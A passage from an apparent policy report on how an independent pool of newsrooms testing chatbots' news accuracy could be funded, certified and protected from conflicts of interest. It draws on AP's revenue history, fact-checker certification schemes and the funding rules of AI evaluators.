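A pool could use the same software as the consortia. MLCommons' testing program, ModelBench, is open source, and so is Moonshot, the toolkit Singapore's institute used for its tests. A pool could adapt either one to send its daily anchor questions through the companies' programming interfaces and save the answers. Journalists could then put a few of the same questions to the public apps each week, to check whether the apps and the interfaces still give similar answers.

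## Who pays, and what happens when a large payer leaves

The 22 broadcasters supported their test mainly by contributing their journalists' time, which is easier to do once than every month. Monthly rounds of the same size would need about 11 full-time journalists to mark the answers. If each journalist costs €70,000 a year, and translation, software and coordination cost another €230,000, a continuous test would cost €1 million a year. A pool would have to raise that money every year, even after a large payer left. AP and the world's fact-checkers have both recently lost a large payer.

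### AP and its newspapers

Fees from American newspapers once provided virtually all of AP's revenue. By 2007 they made up 25% of the $710 million total, according to MacMillan's *AP cuts newspaper rates, moves to protect web news*.

Many newspapers threatened to leave AP in 2008 and 2009, as their advertising income fell. Columbia University's *AP Fights Back* describes how editors at the *Charlotte Observer* began to wonder why they paid for national and foreign news that their readers could find on the web. By April 2009, about 180 newspapers had given notice. AP cut its fees by $30 million for 2009 and by another $35 million for 2010, and offered a cheaper service with less national and world news. It also reduced the notice period from two years to one and offered a discount to newspapers that kept the longer period.

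Strupp reported in *50 Papers Rescind Associated Press Cancellation Notices* that about 50 newspapers then withdrew their notices. Poynter (2010) found that in the end no newspaper of any size had left.

The long notice period gave AP time to negotiate, but it also gave the newspapers an easy way to bargain. An AP spokesman told the American Journalism Review that many had given notice in earlier years and withdrawn it before the two years were up. A newspaper risked little by doing this, and in 2009 the notices probably helped lower everyone's fees. AP had to make up the difference by cutting costs, for example by leaving jobs unfilled.

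The cheaper services did not keep the largest customers for good. In 2014 AP's basic service cost about half as much as the full one, which cost a typical big-city newspaper more than $1 million a year, according to Poynter (2014). Ten years later Gannett and McClatchy, newspaper chains with more than 230 outlets between them, said they would stop using AP's journalism. Gannett told its editors to stop within days, although its contract ran to the end of 2024, and signed an agreement with Reuters. But it kept paying for AP's election counts and its *Stylebook*, a usage guide, according to *Gannett, McClatchy news chains say they will stop using Associated Press content* (Bauder, 2024). Gannett could get foreign news from a rival agency, but a national vote count would have been harder to replace.

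In March 2026 a third chain, Lee Enterprises, asked to leave on 26 April, eight months before its contract ended. Lee wanted more local news, which AP was moving away from. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes AP's reply that the contract gave it complete discretion over its coverage and that Lee had identified no breach. AP said it could charge 1% interest a month on late payments, or stop supplying Lee's newspapers and still collect payment. These terms may protect AP's income until December, but they give Lee no reason to renew.

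AP can survive such losses because it has found other customers. Over four years, its revenue from newspapers fell by 25% while its revenue from technology companies tripled. Big newspaper companies now provide only about 10% of its income. OpenAI and Google were already customers when Anthropic signed a deal for election-night data just before the November 2026 midterms. Neither side disclosed the price or length of the deal (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

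The new customers also affect what AP produces. In April 2026 it offered buyouts to more than 120 American staff as it shifted towards video and national stories, the change Lee objected to. Every newspaper that leaves gives AP less reason to cover what the remaining newspapers want, even though newspapers still elect its board. A testing pool that replaced its members' fees with income from AI companies could similarly end up with more questions that help engineers and fewer about local politics in Slovakia.

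### How Meta paid fact-checkers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its programme for fact-checking posts in December 2016 and began paying the fact-checkers in 2017. To take part, an outlet needed certification from the IFCN or, in Europe, from a similar regional network. Meta then signed a contract with the outlet.

Meta's software suggested posts that might be false, and fact-checkers could also find others themselves. They chose which posts to check, published an article explaining the evidence, and gave each post a rating such as "false", "altered" or "missing context". Meta added a label linking to the article and showed posts with the worst ratings to fewer people. Fact-checkers could not remove posts. Meta decided how much each rating reduced a post's reach and exempted some posts, including those by politicians.

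The fact-checkers therefore reached their own verdicts, but Meta controlled the payments and the effect of the verdicts on its platforms. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending the programme in the United States, partly because, it said, fact-checkers were politically biased. American outlets lost both the payments and the labels. They could still publish their articles, but people who saw a false post on Facebook no longer got a link to them.

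A testing pool that publishes its own results would be less exposed than the fact-checkers to a large payer leaving, because a company that stopped paying could not stop people from reading the results. If the pool signed a contract to correct a company's chatbot answers, it would be in the same position as the fact-checkers, since the company could end both the payments and the corrections.

### The fact-checkers' income after 2024

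The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 outlets in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of the network. Meta's programme provided an average of 45.5% of revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, although it had formally ended only in the United States. The share from a similar TikTok programme fell from 11.9% to 5.1%.

Each outlet's percentages had to add up to 100, but the published averages for the 11 revenue sources add up to 128, probably because some averages exclude outlets with no income from that source. So 34.3% is probably not Meta's share of all the money that fact-checkers received. The fall is still informative if the network calculated both years in the same way.

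Of the 137 outlets that answered the survey, 56.9% got at least half of their revenue from a single source, and 34.3% got at least three-quarters. Among outlets in Meta's programme, 37.7% relied on Meta for more than half of their income. Of all respondents, only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable, while 67.2% described them as vulnerable and 8.8% as in crisis. The survey went to outlets that were certified in February 2026, so it would have missed any that had already closed.

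Meta withdrew, and the United States also closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had supported journalism in many poorer countries. The founder of the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had relied mainly on Meta, also led a second organisation that lost USAID money. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) describes how the centre turned to private companies and government bodies, including the police, who worked with it on online scams. The police may be good partners on scams, but the centre may one day have to fact-check police statements.

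More readers did not bring in more money. In 2025, 62% of outlets reported a larger audience, but 45.3% reported lower revenue. Almost all outlets (96.4%) made all their fact-checks free to read, because a correction does little good if the people who believed the falsehood can't see it. Chatbot test results have the same value to the public and would be just as hard to charge for.

### What happens when ten members leave

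Suppose 50 newsrooms split a pool's annual cost of €1 million equally, each paying €20,000. If ten leave, the other 40 have to pay €25,000 each. If the pool publishes all its results, the ten that left still get them without paying.

Now suppose the results are worth €30,000 a year to each newsroom, or €1.5 million in total, which is more than the pool costs. A member gains only €10,000 after paying its fee, while a newsroom that leaves gains the full €30,000 for as long as the others keep paying. But once 17 have left, the remaining 33 would each have to pay about €30,300, more than the results are worth to them. The pool would then probably collapse, although all 50 newsrooms would have been better off keeping it.

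The total cost would fall a little as members left, because the pool would have fewer answers to mark. If each newsroom's set of answers costs €8,000 to mark, ten departures would save €80,000, and each remaining newsroom would pay €23,000 instead of the €25,000 it would owe if the total cost stayed the same. But the pool could lose several languages.

Losing one large payer can do more damage than losing ten small ones. If one broadcaster pays €300,000 of a €1 million budget and the other 49 members split the rest equally, they pay about €14,300 each. If the broadcaster leaves and the budget stays the same, their fee rises by 43% to about €20,400. If all 50 members paid equally and ten left, the fee would rise by 25%.

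Real newsrooms consider more than cost. The broadcasters in the EBU study gave their journalists' time to a test whose results anyone could read, partly because informing the public is their job. But they did this only once, and an editor who has to cut staff may find it hard to defend a yearly fee for results that everyone else can read for free.

### Giving members a reason to stay

The simplest remedy is to give members something non-members don't get, such as early access to the results or more detail. In the example, a newsroom that cares only about cost will stay if these extras are worth more to it than the €20,000 fee. Two weeks of early access is probably not worth that much, since few newsrooms would use it to publish an exclusive story.

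Detailed results about a member's own journalism could be worth more. A pool could send each newsroom every answer in which a chatbot misquoted it or credited it with a claim it never made. The newsroom's lawyers could use these answers to demand corrections, and its managers could use them in licence negotiations with AI companies. Like AP's election counts, this information would be hard to get anywhere else.

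A pool that keeps its results from the public does less for the people who use chatbots. But readers would lose little if the pool immediately published all the error rates and serious mistakes it found, and kept back only the full lists for each newsroom.

A cheaper test also makes free riding less tempting. If a program marked most of the answers and journalists checked a sample, monthly rounds would need about one full-time marker instead of 11. The pool would then cost about €300,000 a year, plus the cost of running the program, or a little over €6,000 for each of 50 members. To keep members, the private reports would have to be worth only slightly more than that to each of them.

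Small newsrooms may not be able to afford even this, but someone else could pay for them. The AP Fund for Journalism gives 200 local newsrooms AP's election coverage until the end of 2026, according to Editor & Publisher's *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide* (2026). Google, Microsoft and several foundations are among the donors. Such a subsidy can bring in newsrooms that would not otherwise join, but they may leave when it runs out.

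### Notice periods, levies and endowments

With a notice period of one year, the ten departing newsrooms in the example would pay another €200,000 between them. The others would have a year to find new members or cut costs. But a newsroom with an uncertain budget may refuse to join if it can't leave quickly. AP dealt with this by letting newspapers choose their notice period and charging less for a longer one. If a pool relies on its members' labour, a newsroom that is about to leave may mark its last answers carelessly, so it would be safer to take its final year's contribution in money.

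Under a compulsory levy, nobody can avoid the cost by leaving. Several countries already pay for public broadcasting this way, and a law could make AI companies or news publishers pay for testing. But a government could cut the levy after a result it disliked, such as a minister's claim being marked false. Parliament could fix the rate for several years and have the money collected by a separate body that has no say over the test questions. This would protect the funding from a sudden political reaction, but a determined majority could still cut it.

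An endowment would make the pool independent of its members' budgets, because the pool would invest the money and use the returns to fund its work. At a yearly payout of 4%, a budget of €1 million would need an endowment of €25 million. That is a lot for newsrooms to raise, but a large donor could afford it. In October 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

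A donor might still prefer to spend the money sooner, since people may get their news from very different products in ten years. An endowment half the size would be a reasonable compromise. It would cut the fee in the example from €20,000 to €10,000, so the extras for members would need to be worth only half as much.

### Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies

Groups that evaluate AI must decide whether to take money from the companies whose models they examine. AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank on AI auditing, accepts free use of models but no cash from the developers of the most advanced ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The table compares its policy with those of three other organisations. METR's rules come from its website, and those of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, come from its *We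 are committed to transparency*.

| | Cash from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Free use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI | No | Yes, from staff below executive level | Yes |
| METR | No | No, if they work for a leading developer | Yes, a significant amount |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of yearly revenue | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | Yes, for particular projects | Not stated | Not stated |

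Refusing AI companies' money makes it harder to fund staff. METR competes with the companies for researchers, and its founder, Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree because the companies' pay has risen so steeply. Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, out of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. At the planned rate of spending, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months. A newsroom pool could more easily refuse the companies' money, because it mainly needs journalists, and AI companies are not competing to hire people who can check news stories in languages such as Finnish.

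Refusing cash doesn't remove all dependence either, because free use of a model is worth money and a company can withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that evaluators may soften their criticism for fear of losing access to future models. AVERI has several possible suppliers. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that five developers had offered it free use by the time it launched. A newsroom pool can avoid the problem by paying the ordinary price for the products it tests, which would cost much less than marking the answers.

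The money then has to come from donors, and there may be very few of them. Coefficient Giving gave more than nine tenths of the money Epoch AI received in donations with a published amount. Epoch AI requires full editorial independence on paid projects, but that would not help it pay salaries if its main donor stopped giving.

Donors can also fail suddenly. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Much of the next wave of giving will probably come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If those shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give, possibly just when struggling companies were tempted to cut corners on safety. Coefficient's chief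 executive, Alexander Berger, argues that philanthropy has a role because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. That is a good argument for using donations to start a pool, but a weaker one for depending on them indefinitely.

### Making AI companies pay through a fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could hire a lenient one. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

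Brundage and colleagues draw their main warning from the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. They see a similar danger when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by 31 December appear set to choose and pay theirs.

Auditors in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of their yearly fees as the most they can safely take from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors can meet these limits, because only six companies build the most advanced models. Even an auditor that worked for all six, and had no other clients, would get an average of nearly 17% of its fees from each. A common fund avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't have to please any single company.

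The fund could depend on one company. Suppose four companies contribute $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. If the largest contributor left, the fund would lose half its income. Multi-year commitments would delay the loss, but only a law could make the companies stay.

Koivula and Tlaie find an encouraging precedent in Germany, where more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The businessmen had a strong reason to pay because a faulty boiler could destroy their own property. A chatbot that gives the wrong election date harms the voter more than the company that made it. Companies might therefore pay willingly for tests that prevent disasters they would be blamed for, but not for tests of everyday news answers.

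If they agreed, a newsroom pool with a budget of about $1 million would need only one fiftieth of the largest company's contribution. But the fund's managers would have to treat chatbots' accuracy on the news as part of their task, and the proposal is mainly about severe risks.

Insurers are another possible source of money. An insurer that covers an AI company loses money if an audit misses a serious fault, so it has good reason to want accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer would probably take an interest in false statements about named people, which can lead to lawsuits, but it would have less reason to pay for tests of general knowledge, such as whether a chatbot knows who governs Portugal.

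### Spreading the risk

Another proposal is for AI companies, governments and donors to jointly fund independent evaluators, provided that the evaluators could survive the loss of any one funder and that the companies hold no board seats.

A testing pool would need more protection than keeping companies off its board. Meta could put fact-checkers' finances at risk without any board seats, simply by ending its payments. A limit on each funder's share gives better protection, but several funders may leave at once. In 2025, the shares of fact-checkers' revenue from Meta and TikTok both fell. If four AI companies each provided 10% of a pool's budget, the pool could lose 40% of its budget if they all withdrew. FAR.AI's 10% limit is safer because it applies to all for-profit developers combined.

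A strict limit can also leave a pool short of money, especially at the start, when only one foundation or broadcaster may be willing to pay. The pool could accept a large first grant on condition that the donor's share falls each year, for example from 60% to 20% over four years. The donor would know from the beginning when its share would fall, and the pool would have to find other payers by then.

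If that fails, a reserve gives the pool time to look for new members. Savings of €500,000 would replace the lost income for 20 months if the departing funder had paid €300,000 a year, but for only ten months if it had paid €600,000. Meanwhile, the pool could keep asking its anchor questions, so that losing the funder did not leave a gap in the results.

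## Certifying the testers

A pool with secure funding can still score chatbots badly, and a company with a poor score has an incentive to call the testers careless or biased. Certification could help a pool answer such doubts, as it does for fact-checkers. The IFCN's code began in September 2016 with 35 organisations. By March 2026 it had 163 certified outlets and another 22 were renewing, according to the Polish fact-checker Demagog (2026).

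### How the IFCN certifies an outlet

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets 31 criteria, six of which decide who can apply. An applicant must be a registered organisation, or a separate unit of one, that exists to check facts. IFCN's *Lignes directrices pour les candidatures* (2023), a French translation of the guidelines for applicants, requires an average of at least one fact check a week over the past six months, or over a year if the country already has five certified outlets. At least three-quarters of the fact checks must be about matters that affect people's welfare. An applicant may take money from a state, but no state, party or politician may control its editorial work.

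The other 25 criteria come under five commitments:

- fairness, which means using the same standard of evidence whoever made the claim, and not supporting parties or policies
- sources, with enough links for readers to repeat the check, and more than one source for each key point if more than one exists
- funding and organisation, including the name of every funder that provides 5% or more of an independent outlet's revenue
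- method, with a public explanation of how the outlet chooses and researches claims
- corrections, with a public policy that the outlet follows

The applicant submits a spreadsheet with links to at least 26 fact checks, or 52 if it has to cover a whole year. It picks ten that it thinks show its impartiality and explains why. It also gives two examples of how it answered requests for corrections, if it received any.

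An outside assessor, usually a journalism professor or a senior or retired journalist, then judges whether the applicant meets each criterion. The assessor must first declare any conflict of interest. The guidelines list warning signs, such as regular use of anonymous sources without good reason, loaded language, or a false office address. According to an older page on the IFCN's website, applicants paid $200 and assessors received $350.

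The assessor only makes a recommendation, which the IFCN's director and advisory board review before the board takes a final vote. The voting members come from fact-checking outlets, while the board's independent members do not vote on applications, according to IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*. Fact-checkers decide whether to admit other fact-checkers, who may compete with them for grants or for Meta's money. The arrangement is a little like AP's old system, but the IFCN has written criteria and an outside assessor. Board members cannot vote on their own outlet's application and should step aside if they have another conflict of interest.

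In 2024 the IFCN reviewed 226 applications, 165 of them renewals, and certified 116 outlets, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* (2025). A review took about six months, so some of the other 110 applications were probably unfinished rather than rejected. After five renewals, an outlet now renews every two years, which leaves assessors more time for newcomers.

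### What the assessor does not check

The IFCN certifies an outlet's procedures and openness. None of the 31 criteria limits how many verdicts an outlet can get wrong, and the guidelines do not call for assessors to research the claims again. An assessor who did so, and spent three hours on each of the ten chosen fact checks, would earn less than $12 an hour.

Good procedures probably reduce mistakes, and they also make mistakes easier to find, because readers can follow the links and ask for a correction. But an outlet could misread a statistic every week and still keep its certificate, as long as it corrected the errors people pointed out.

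Comparing different outlets' verdicts on the same claims gives some idea of how reliable those verdicts are. In a study published in 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, had both checked. After the researchers allowed for small differences between the rating scales, the verdicts conflicted in only one case. That is impressive, but many of the claims were plainly false viral rumours. Chloe Lim's 2018 study compared PolitiFact's verdicts on politicians' statements with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

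Chatbot answers often fall between accurate and false, for example when context is missing, so the 85% agreement in the SIMODS study is probably a better guide to the agreement a pool could expect. Even perfect agreement would not prove two markers right, since both might have relied on the same faulty article.

### The European scheme

More than 40 fact-checking organisations drew up a separate European code and approved it in 2022. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) certifies outlets against this *Code of Standards*. The code covers most of the same topics as the IFCN's, but the certification procedure differs in several ways.

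| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | One | Two, neither of whom knows who the other is |
| Who decides | Advisory board and director | Governance Body, by a two-thirds majority |
| Minimum output | One fact check a week | Four a month in each relevant language, for a year |
| Public list of funders | Those providing 5% or more | Those providing over 5%, plus all online platforms and public funders |
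| Appeal after a rejection | No, the vote is final | Yes, with new assessors |
| Renewal | Every two years after five renewals, more often before that | Every two years |
| Wait before reapplying after expulsion | Two years | Three to five years |

The two assessors have 30 days and get €350 each, according to the EFCSN's page on becoming an assessor. If they disagree about a criterion, the Governance Body learns that the evidence is unclear, which a single assessor might never notice. The EFCSN also rotates assessors, so the same pair does not judge an outlet twice in a row.

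A testing pool could copy the EFCSN's rule for outlets that publish in several languages. These outlets have to show that they apply the same standards in every language. If the evidence is good enough, the EFCSN assesses at least two of the languages; otherwise it assesses each one separately. Under a similar rule, Yle, which marked chatbot answers in Finnish and Swedish for the EBU study, would have to show that its marks in the two languages were comparable.

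The EFCSN also asks members from the applicant's country for their opinion. These members know the local media well, but they may be the applicant's rivals. Their opinion must address the written criteria and does not bind the Governance Body.

Outlets must tell the assessors in confidence about every source that provides at least 1% of their income or €5,000, whichever is higher. But according to the code, neither the assessors nor the Governance Body have any way to verify these statements, so the network relies on the threat of punishment if a statement is later found to be false.

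### Complaints and disputed cases

The IFCN talks privately with an outlet about a minor misunderstanding. For a more serious breach, it publishes a statement with the steps the outlet has agreed to take. It can also suspend an outlet, either to give the outlet time to correct a serious breach or to give itself time to investigate.

The IFCN's guidelines allow expulsion if the breach is very serious, the outlet deliberately hid information that its application required, and the two sides cannot agree on a remedy. Read literally, these conditions would protect an outlet that openly broke the rules and refused to change. A testing pool should be able to expel a member for persistently bad marking even if the member hid nothing.

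One of the best-known disputes involved Science Feedback, the non-profit that later led the SIMODS study. In 2019 it rejected a claim by the anti-abortion group Live Action that abortion is never medically necessary. Four Republican senators complained, and the IFCN investigated and found that Science Feedback had fallen short of the code by not telling readers that two doctors who reviewed the evidence held positions in advocacy organisations. Science Feedback kept its certification. The breach concerned disclosure, so the finding gave readers a reason to recheck the evidence but did not show that the verdict was wrong.

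Critics can use a fact-checker's disclosures against it. In Albania in October 2026, several media outlets used the published accounts of the fact-checker Faktoje to question its funding and independence. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) calls this a coordinated campaign that took the figures out of context. Faktoje thinks the attacks were a response to its work for Meta, which included fact checks about protests in Albania.

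The EFCSN issued a statement in support of Faktoje, but this was not a ruling on a complaint. If somebody filed a complaint against Faktoje, the network would have to judge a member it had already defended in public. A testing pool could avoid this by having one body speak for its members and another handle complaints about them.

Under the European procedure, people must first complain to the outlet. The Governance Body normally examines a single article only if it involves a significant breach of the code. It must hear the outlet's defence, get an outside assessor's opinion and decide within 60 working days. It publishes the outcome in an annual report.

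In its guidelines, the IFCN also promises a yearly report on complaints and how it dealt with them. Orsek and Ozsoy's *IFCN’s Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (2020) has sections on complaints and rejected applications. Since then the network has tightened its complaints system to filter out frivolous complaints and protect fact-checkers from organised harassment. A reader commenting under the 2025 article about the IFCN's annual report objected that there was no public record of complaints. A testing pool could protect its members from harassment and still publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld and why.

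### Reviewing the code for AI

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) planned a full review of its code for 2025 and 2026, partly because of generative AI. The code's published commitments do not mention AI, although fact-checkers use it widely. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 53.3% of outlets had built AI tools into their work, and 77.4% used them for research. Only 40% of those that answered a question about disclosure said they told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact check, although about half said the question did not apply to them.

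If a journalist asks ChatGPT to help judge an answer from ChatGPT, it may repeat the same mistake, and the journalist may mark a wrong answer as correct. A code for testers should therefore forbid markers from using a tested chatbot, or another product built on the same model, as evidence. A pool that uses an AI judge should name the model and publish how often people agreed with it.

### Reporting rules for AI evaluators

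AI evaluators have begun to write rules for their own work. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who use automatic grading. It recommends that they decide what to measure before they start, and that they compare the automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends that they keep complete records of the model's answers, the AI judge's decisions, and the model version and settings. They should number each version of the test so that readers can trace a result to the questions that produced it.

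The guide warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. A newsroom that tried several wordings and kept the one that made Gemini look worst would exaggerate Gemini's faults. It should choose the wording on practice questions and then use that wording on different questions for the published score.

A newsroom pool would still need its own rules, because the guide does not cover how to write new tests or interpret the results. The guide also suggests turning off internet access where it is not essential, to stop models from finding the answers online, but a test of chatbots on the news usually needs web search because the public uses it.

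*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the AAIMES Network's advice, focuses on reporting. It recommends that evaluators at least explain the test's purpose and method, the exact system they tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

The Canadian advice allows different readers to see different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and developers may get details of the faults they need to fix. The advice also recommends holding back a large share of the test questions.

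*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this kind of information. The form covers the scope and method of a test, who the evaluators are, what access and resources they had, how the client chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, by how fully they gave this information. Each item scored 2 points if the report covered it fully, 1 if it covered it minimally and 0 if it left it out. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what they tested (1.25) and on limitations (1.30), but badly on access (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

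Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes, and all seven scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Some of this information was available elsewhere. METR, for example, says on its website that it refuses cash from AI companies. But people who read only the report would not know that, and evaluators could add it in a sentence.

Like the IFCN's assessors, Staufer and colleagues judged openness rather than the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed it, if it gave a reason. None of the three documents provides for an outside assessor, a vote or a way to remove an evaluator who breaks the rules. A code for chatbot testers could take much of its text from these documents and its enforcement procedure from the fact-checkers' networks.

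### The IFCN's commitments applied to a chatbot tester

The table turns each commitment into a duty that an assessor could check.

| Commitment | Duty of the tester | What the assessor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Put the same core questions to every chatbot and mark them by the same rules | Search the records for missing answers, or for questions repeated for only one chatbot |
| Sources | Save every answer in full and note the evidence for each mark | Choose 20 marks at random and try to follow the reasoning |
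| Funding and organisation | Publish large funders and any payment, licence deal or lawsuit involving a tested company | Compare the list with accounts and contracts, in confidence |
| Method | File a plan before each round, with the marking rules and the number of questions | Compare the plan with what the tester did |
| Corrections | Let companies and readers challenge a mark, and publish any corrected score | Read the past year's challenges and the replies |

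The assessor should choose which of a newsroom's marked answers to examine. Applicants to the IFCN pick their own ten fact checks. If a newsroom likewise picked ten examples of its best marking, it could easily hide a careless marker.

The plan would stop a tester from secretly changing the rules after seeing the results. Suppose a newsroom decides halfway through marking that a missing link is only a minor fault. Gemini's score would improve sharply, and readers could not tell whether the newsroom had a good reason for the change. With a plan on file, the newsroom would have to publish both scores and explain its decision.

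The pool would also need a rule for newcomers. The IFCN does not accept start-ups, according to the Nigerian fact-checker Dubawa, because certification is meant to show that an organisation is mature. A testing pool could require new members to complete two rounds before they receive full certification. Until then, it could publish their results separately and exclude those results from the average.

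Certified fact-checkers already meet some of these duties, such as naming their funders and correcting mistakes. The pool could accept an IFCN or EFCSN certificate as evidence of those and check only the remaining duties, which would spare small outlets a second set of forms.

At the European rate, two assessors would cost €700 per newsroom, so assessing 50 newsrooms every two years would cost €17,500 a year in fees, less than 2% of a €1 million budget. But these duties still mostly concern procedure, so the pool has to test the markers to find out whether their marks are right.

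### Blind re-grading

The assessor could organise an exchange of the kind missing from the EBU study. It would send 100 answers from each newsroom to another that works in the same language, which would mark them without seeing the first marks or the first newsroom's name. For a language with only one newsroom, a university department or a certified fact-checker could do the second marking.

The pool should not simply require a fixed rate of agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for agreement by chance:

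κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two newsrooms each mark 45% of chatbot answers as failures and agree on 85% of all answers. They would agree on about 50.5% by chance, so κ is about 0.70, which is fairly good. If chatbots improve and each newsroom fails only 10% of answers, chance agreement rises to 82%, and 85% agreement then gives a κ of only 0.17. With a fixed pass mark of 85% agreement, newsrooms that rarely agreed on which answers were faulty could keep their certificates.

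A third marker could settle disputed answers, since low agreement alone does not show which newsroom is wrong. The pool could then see whether one newsroom was too strict or the written rule was unclear. If most newsrooms disagree about the same kind of answer, the pool should rewrite the rule before faulting any newsroom.

### Tests with known faults

Laboratories often take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows. A pool could do the same by taking 60 accurate chatbot answers and planting a fault in half of them, such as a wrong date, an invented quotation or a link that does not support the claim. The EBU's list of 38 types of failure would be a good source of faults.

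The pass mark could be 24 of the 30 faults. A journalist who normally finds 90% of such faults would pass about 97% of the time, while one who finds 70% would pass about 16% of the time. A shorter test would distinguish them much less reliably. With ten faults and a pass mark of eight, the weaker journalist would pass 38% of the time.

The test needs the 30 accurate answers because a journalist who marked every answer as faulty would find every fault. The pool could allow each journalist up to three false alarms. It would also need a version of the test in each language, written by someone who knows the local news, because a translated test would not check the local knowledge that makes a Czech or Norwegian marker valuable.

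At 30 minutes an answer, such a test would take each journalist 30 hours. Testing all 271 journalists in the broadcasters' study would have taken about 8,100 hours, more than five times as long as the marking itself. A permanent pool would do better with a small group of regular markers. Eleven full-time markers would need only 330 hours in total, and they would also get more practice.

People may be more careful when they know they are taking a test, so after the first certification, the pool could mix a few planted answers into each ordinary batch without identifying them. It would have to remove the planted answers before calculating the chatbots' scores.

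### Keeping unpublished questions secret

The IFCN wants readers to be able to repeat a fact check, so it asks outlets to publish their sources. A tester cannot publish its questions while they are still in use. The pool could show the questions to the assessor in confidence, as European fact-checkers do with the names of their smaller funders.

Readers would still need to know that the pool had not swapped the questions after seeing the answers. Before each round, the pool could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a word. When the pool later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one.

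The tester should also keep a list of everyone who has seen the questions, and report any leak within a day or two so that the pool can replace the leaked questions. It should not let markers sell training data to AI companies or advise those companies on the subjects the questions cover. These rules protect the questions only until the first round, when the companies receive them.

If the pool suspends a newsroom for breaking the rules, it can still keep the answers that newsroom collected, as long as there is no sign that anyone altered them. Another newsroom can then mark them, which would keep the language in the series while the suspended newsroom retrains its staff.

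## Conflicts of interest and pressure on testers

Certified testers can still have reasons to want or fear a particular result. They may profit when a chatbot does badly. The company they test or a government may be able to punish them. Protection against one problem does little about the others. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it needs them to give it access. AP's member newspapers elect its board, but that did not stop the White House from shutting out AP's reporters in 2025.

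### What publishers stand to gain

Many large news publishers have commercial or legal dealings with AI companies, and some have both. The *New York Times*, which ran the Grok experiment, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in December 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. News Corp's licensing deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns.

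Two of the broadcasters in the EBU study were in disputes with companies they tested. CBC/Radio-Canada and other Canadian publishers sued OpenAI in November 2024. On 20 June 2025, ten days after the broadcasters collected their last answers, news broke that the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action for copying its articles. The letter cited the BBC's first chatbot test as evidence that Perplexity was damaging the broadcaster's reputation. Perplexity replied that the BBC was trying to protect Google's monopoly.

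These disputes do not seem to have decided the ranking, because Perplexity and ChatGPT did best. Gemini came last mainly because of its links, and assessing links takes little judgment. But all 22 broadcasters compete with all four chatbots for people's attention, and the EBU was campaigning for payment and regulation. An interest shared by all the markers could raise every chatbot's failure rate, and this would not show in the ranking.

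A licensing deal can have the opposite effect. A publisher that OpenAI pays has less reason to tell readers that ChatGPT misquotes the news, especially in the months before the deal is up for renewal.

### NewsGuard's own chatbot

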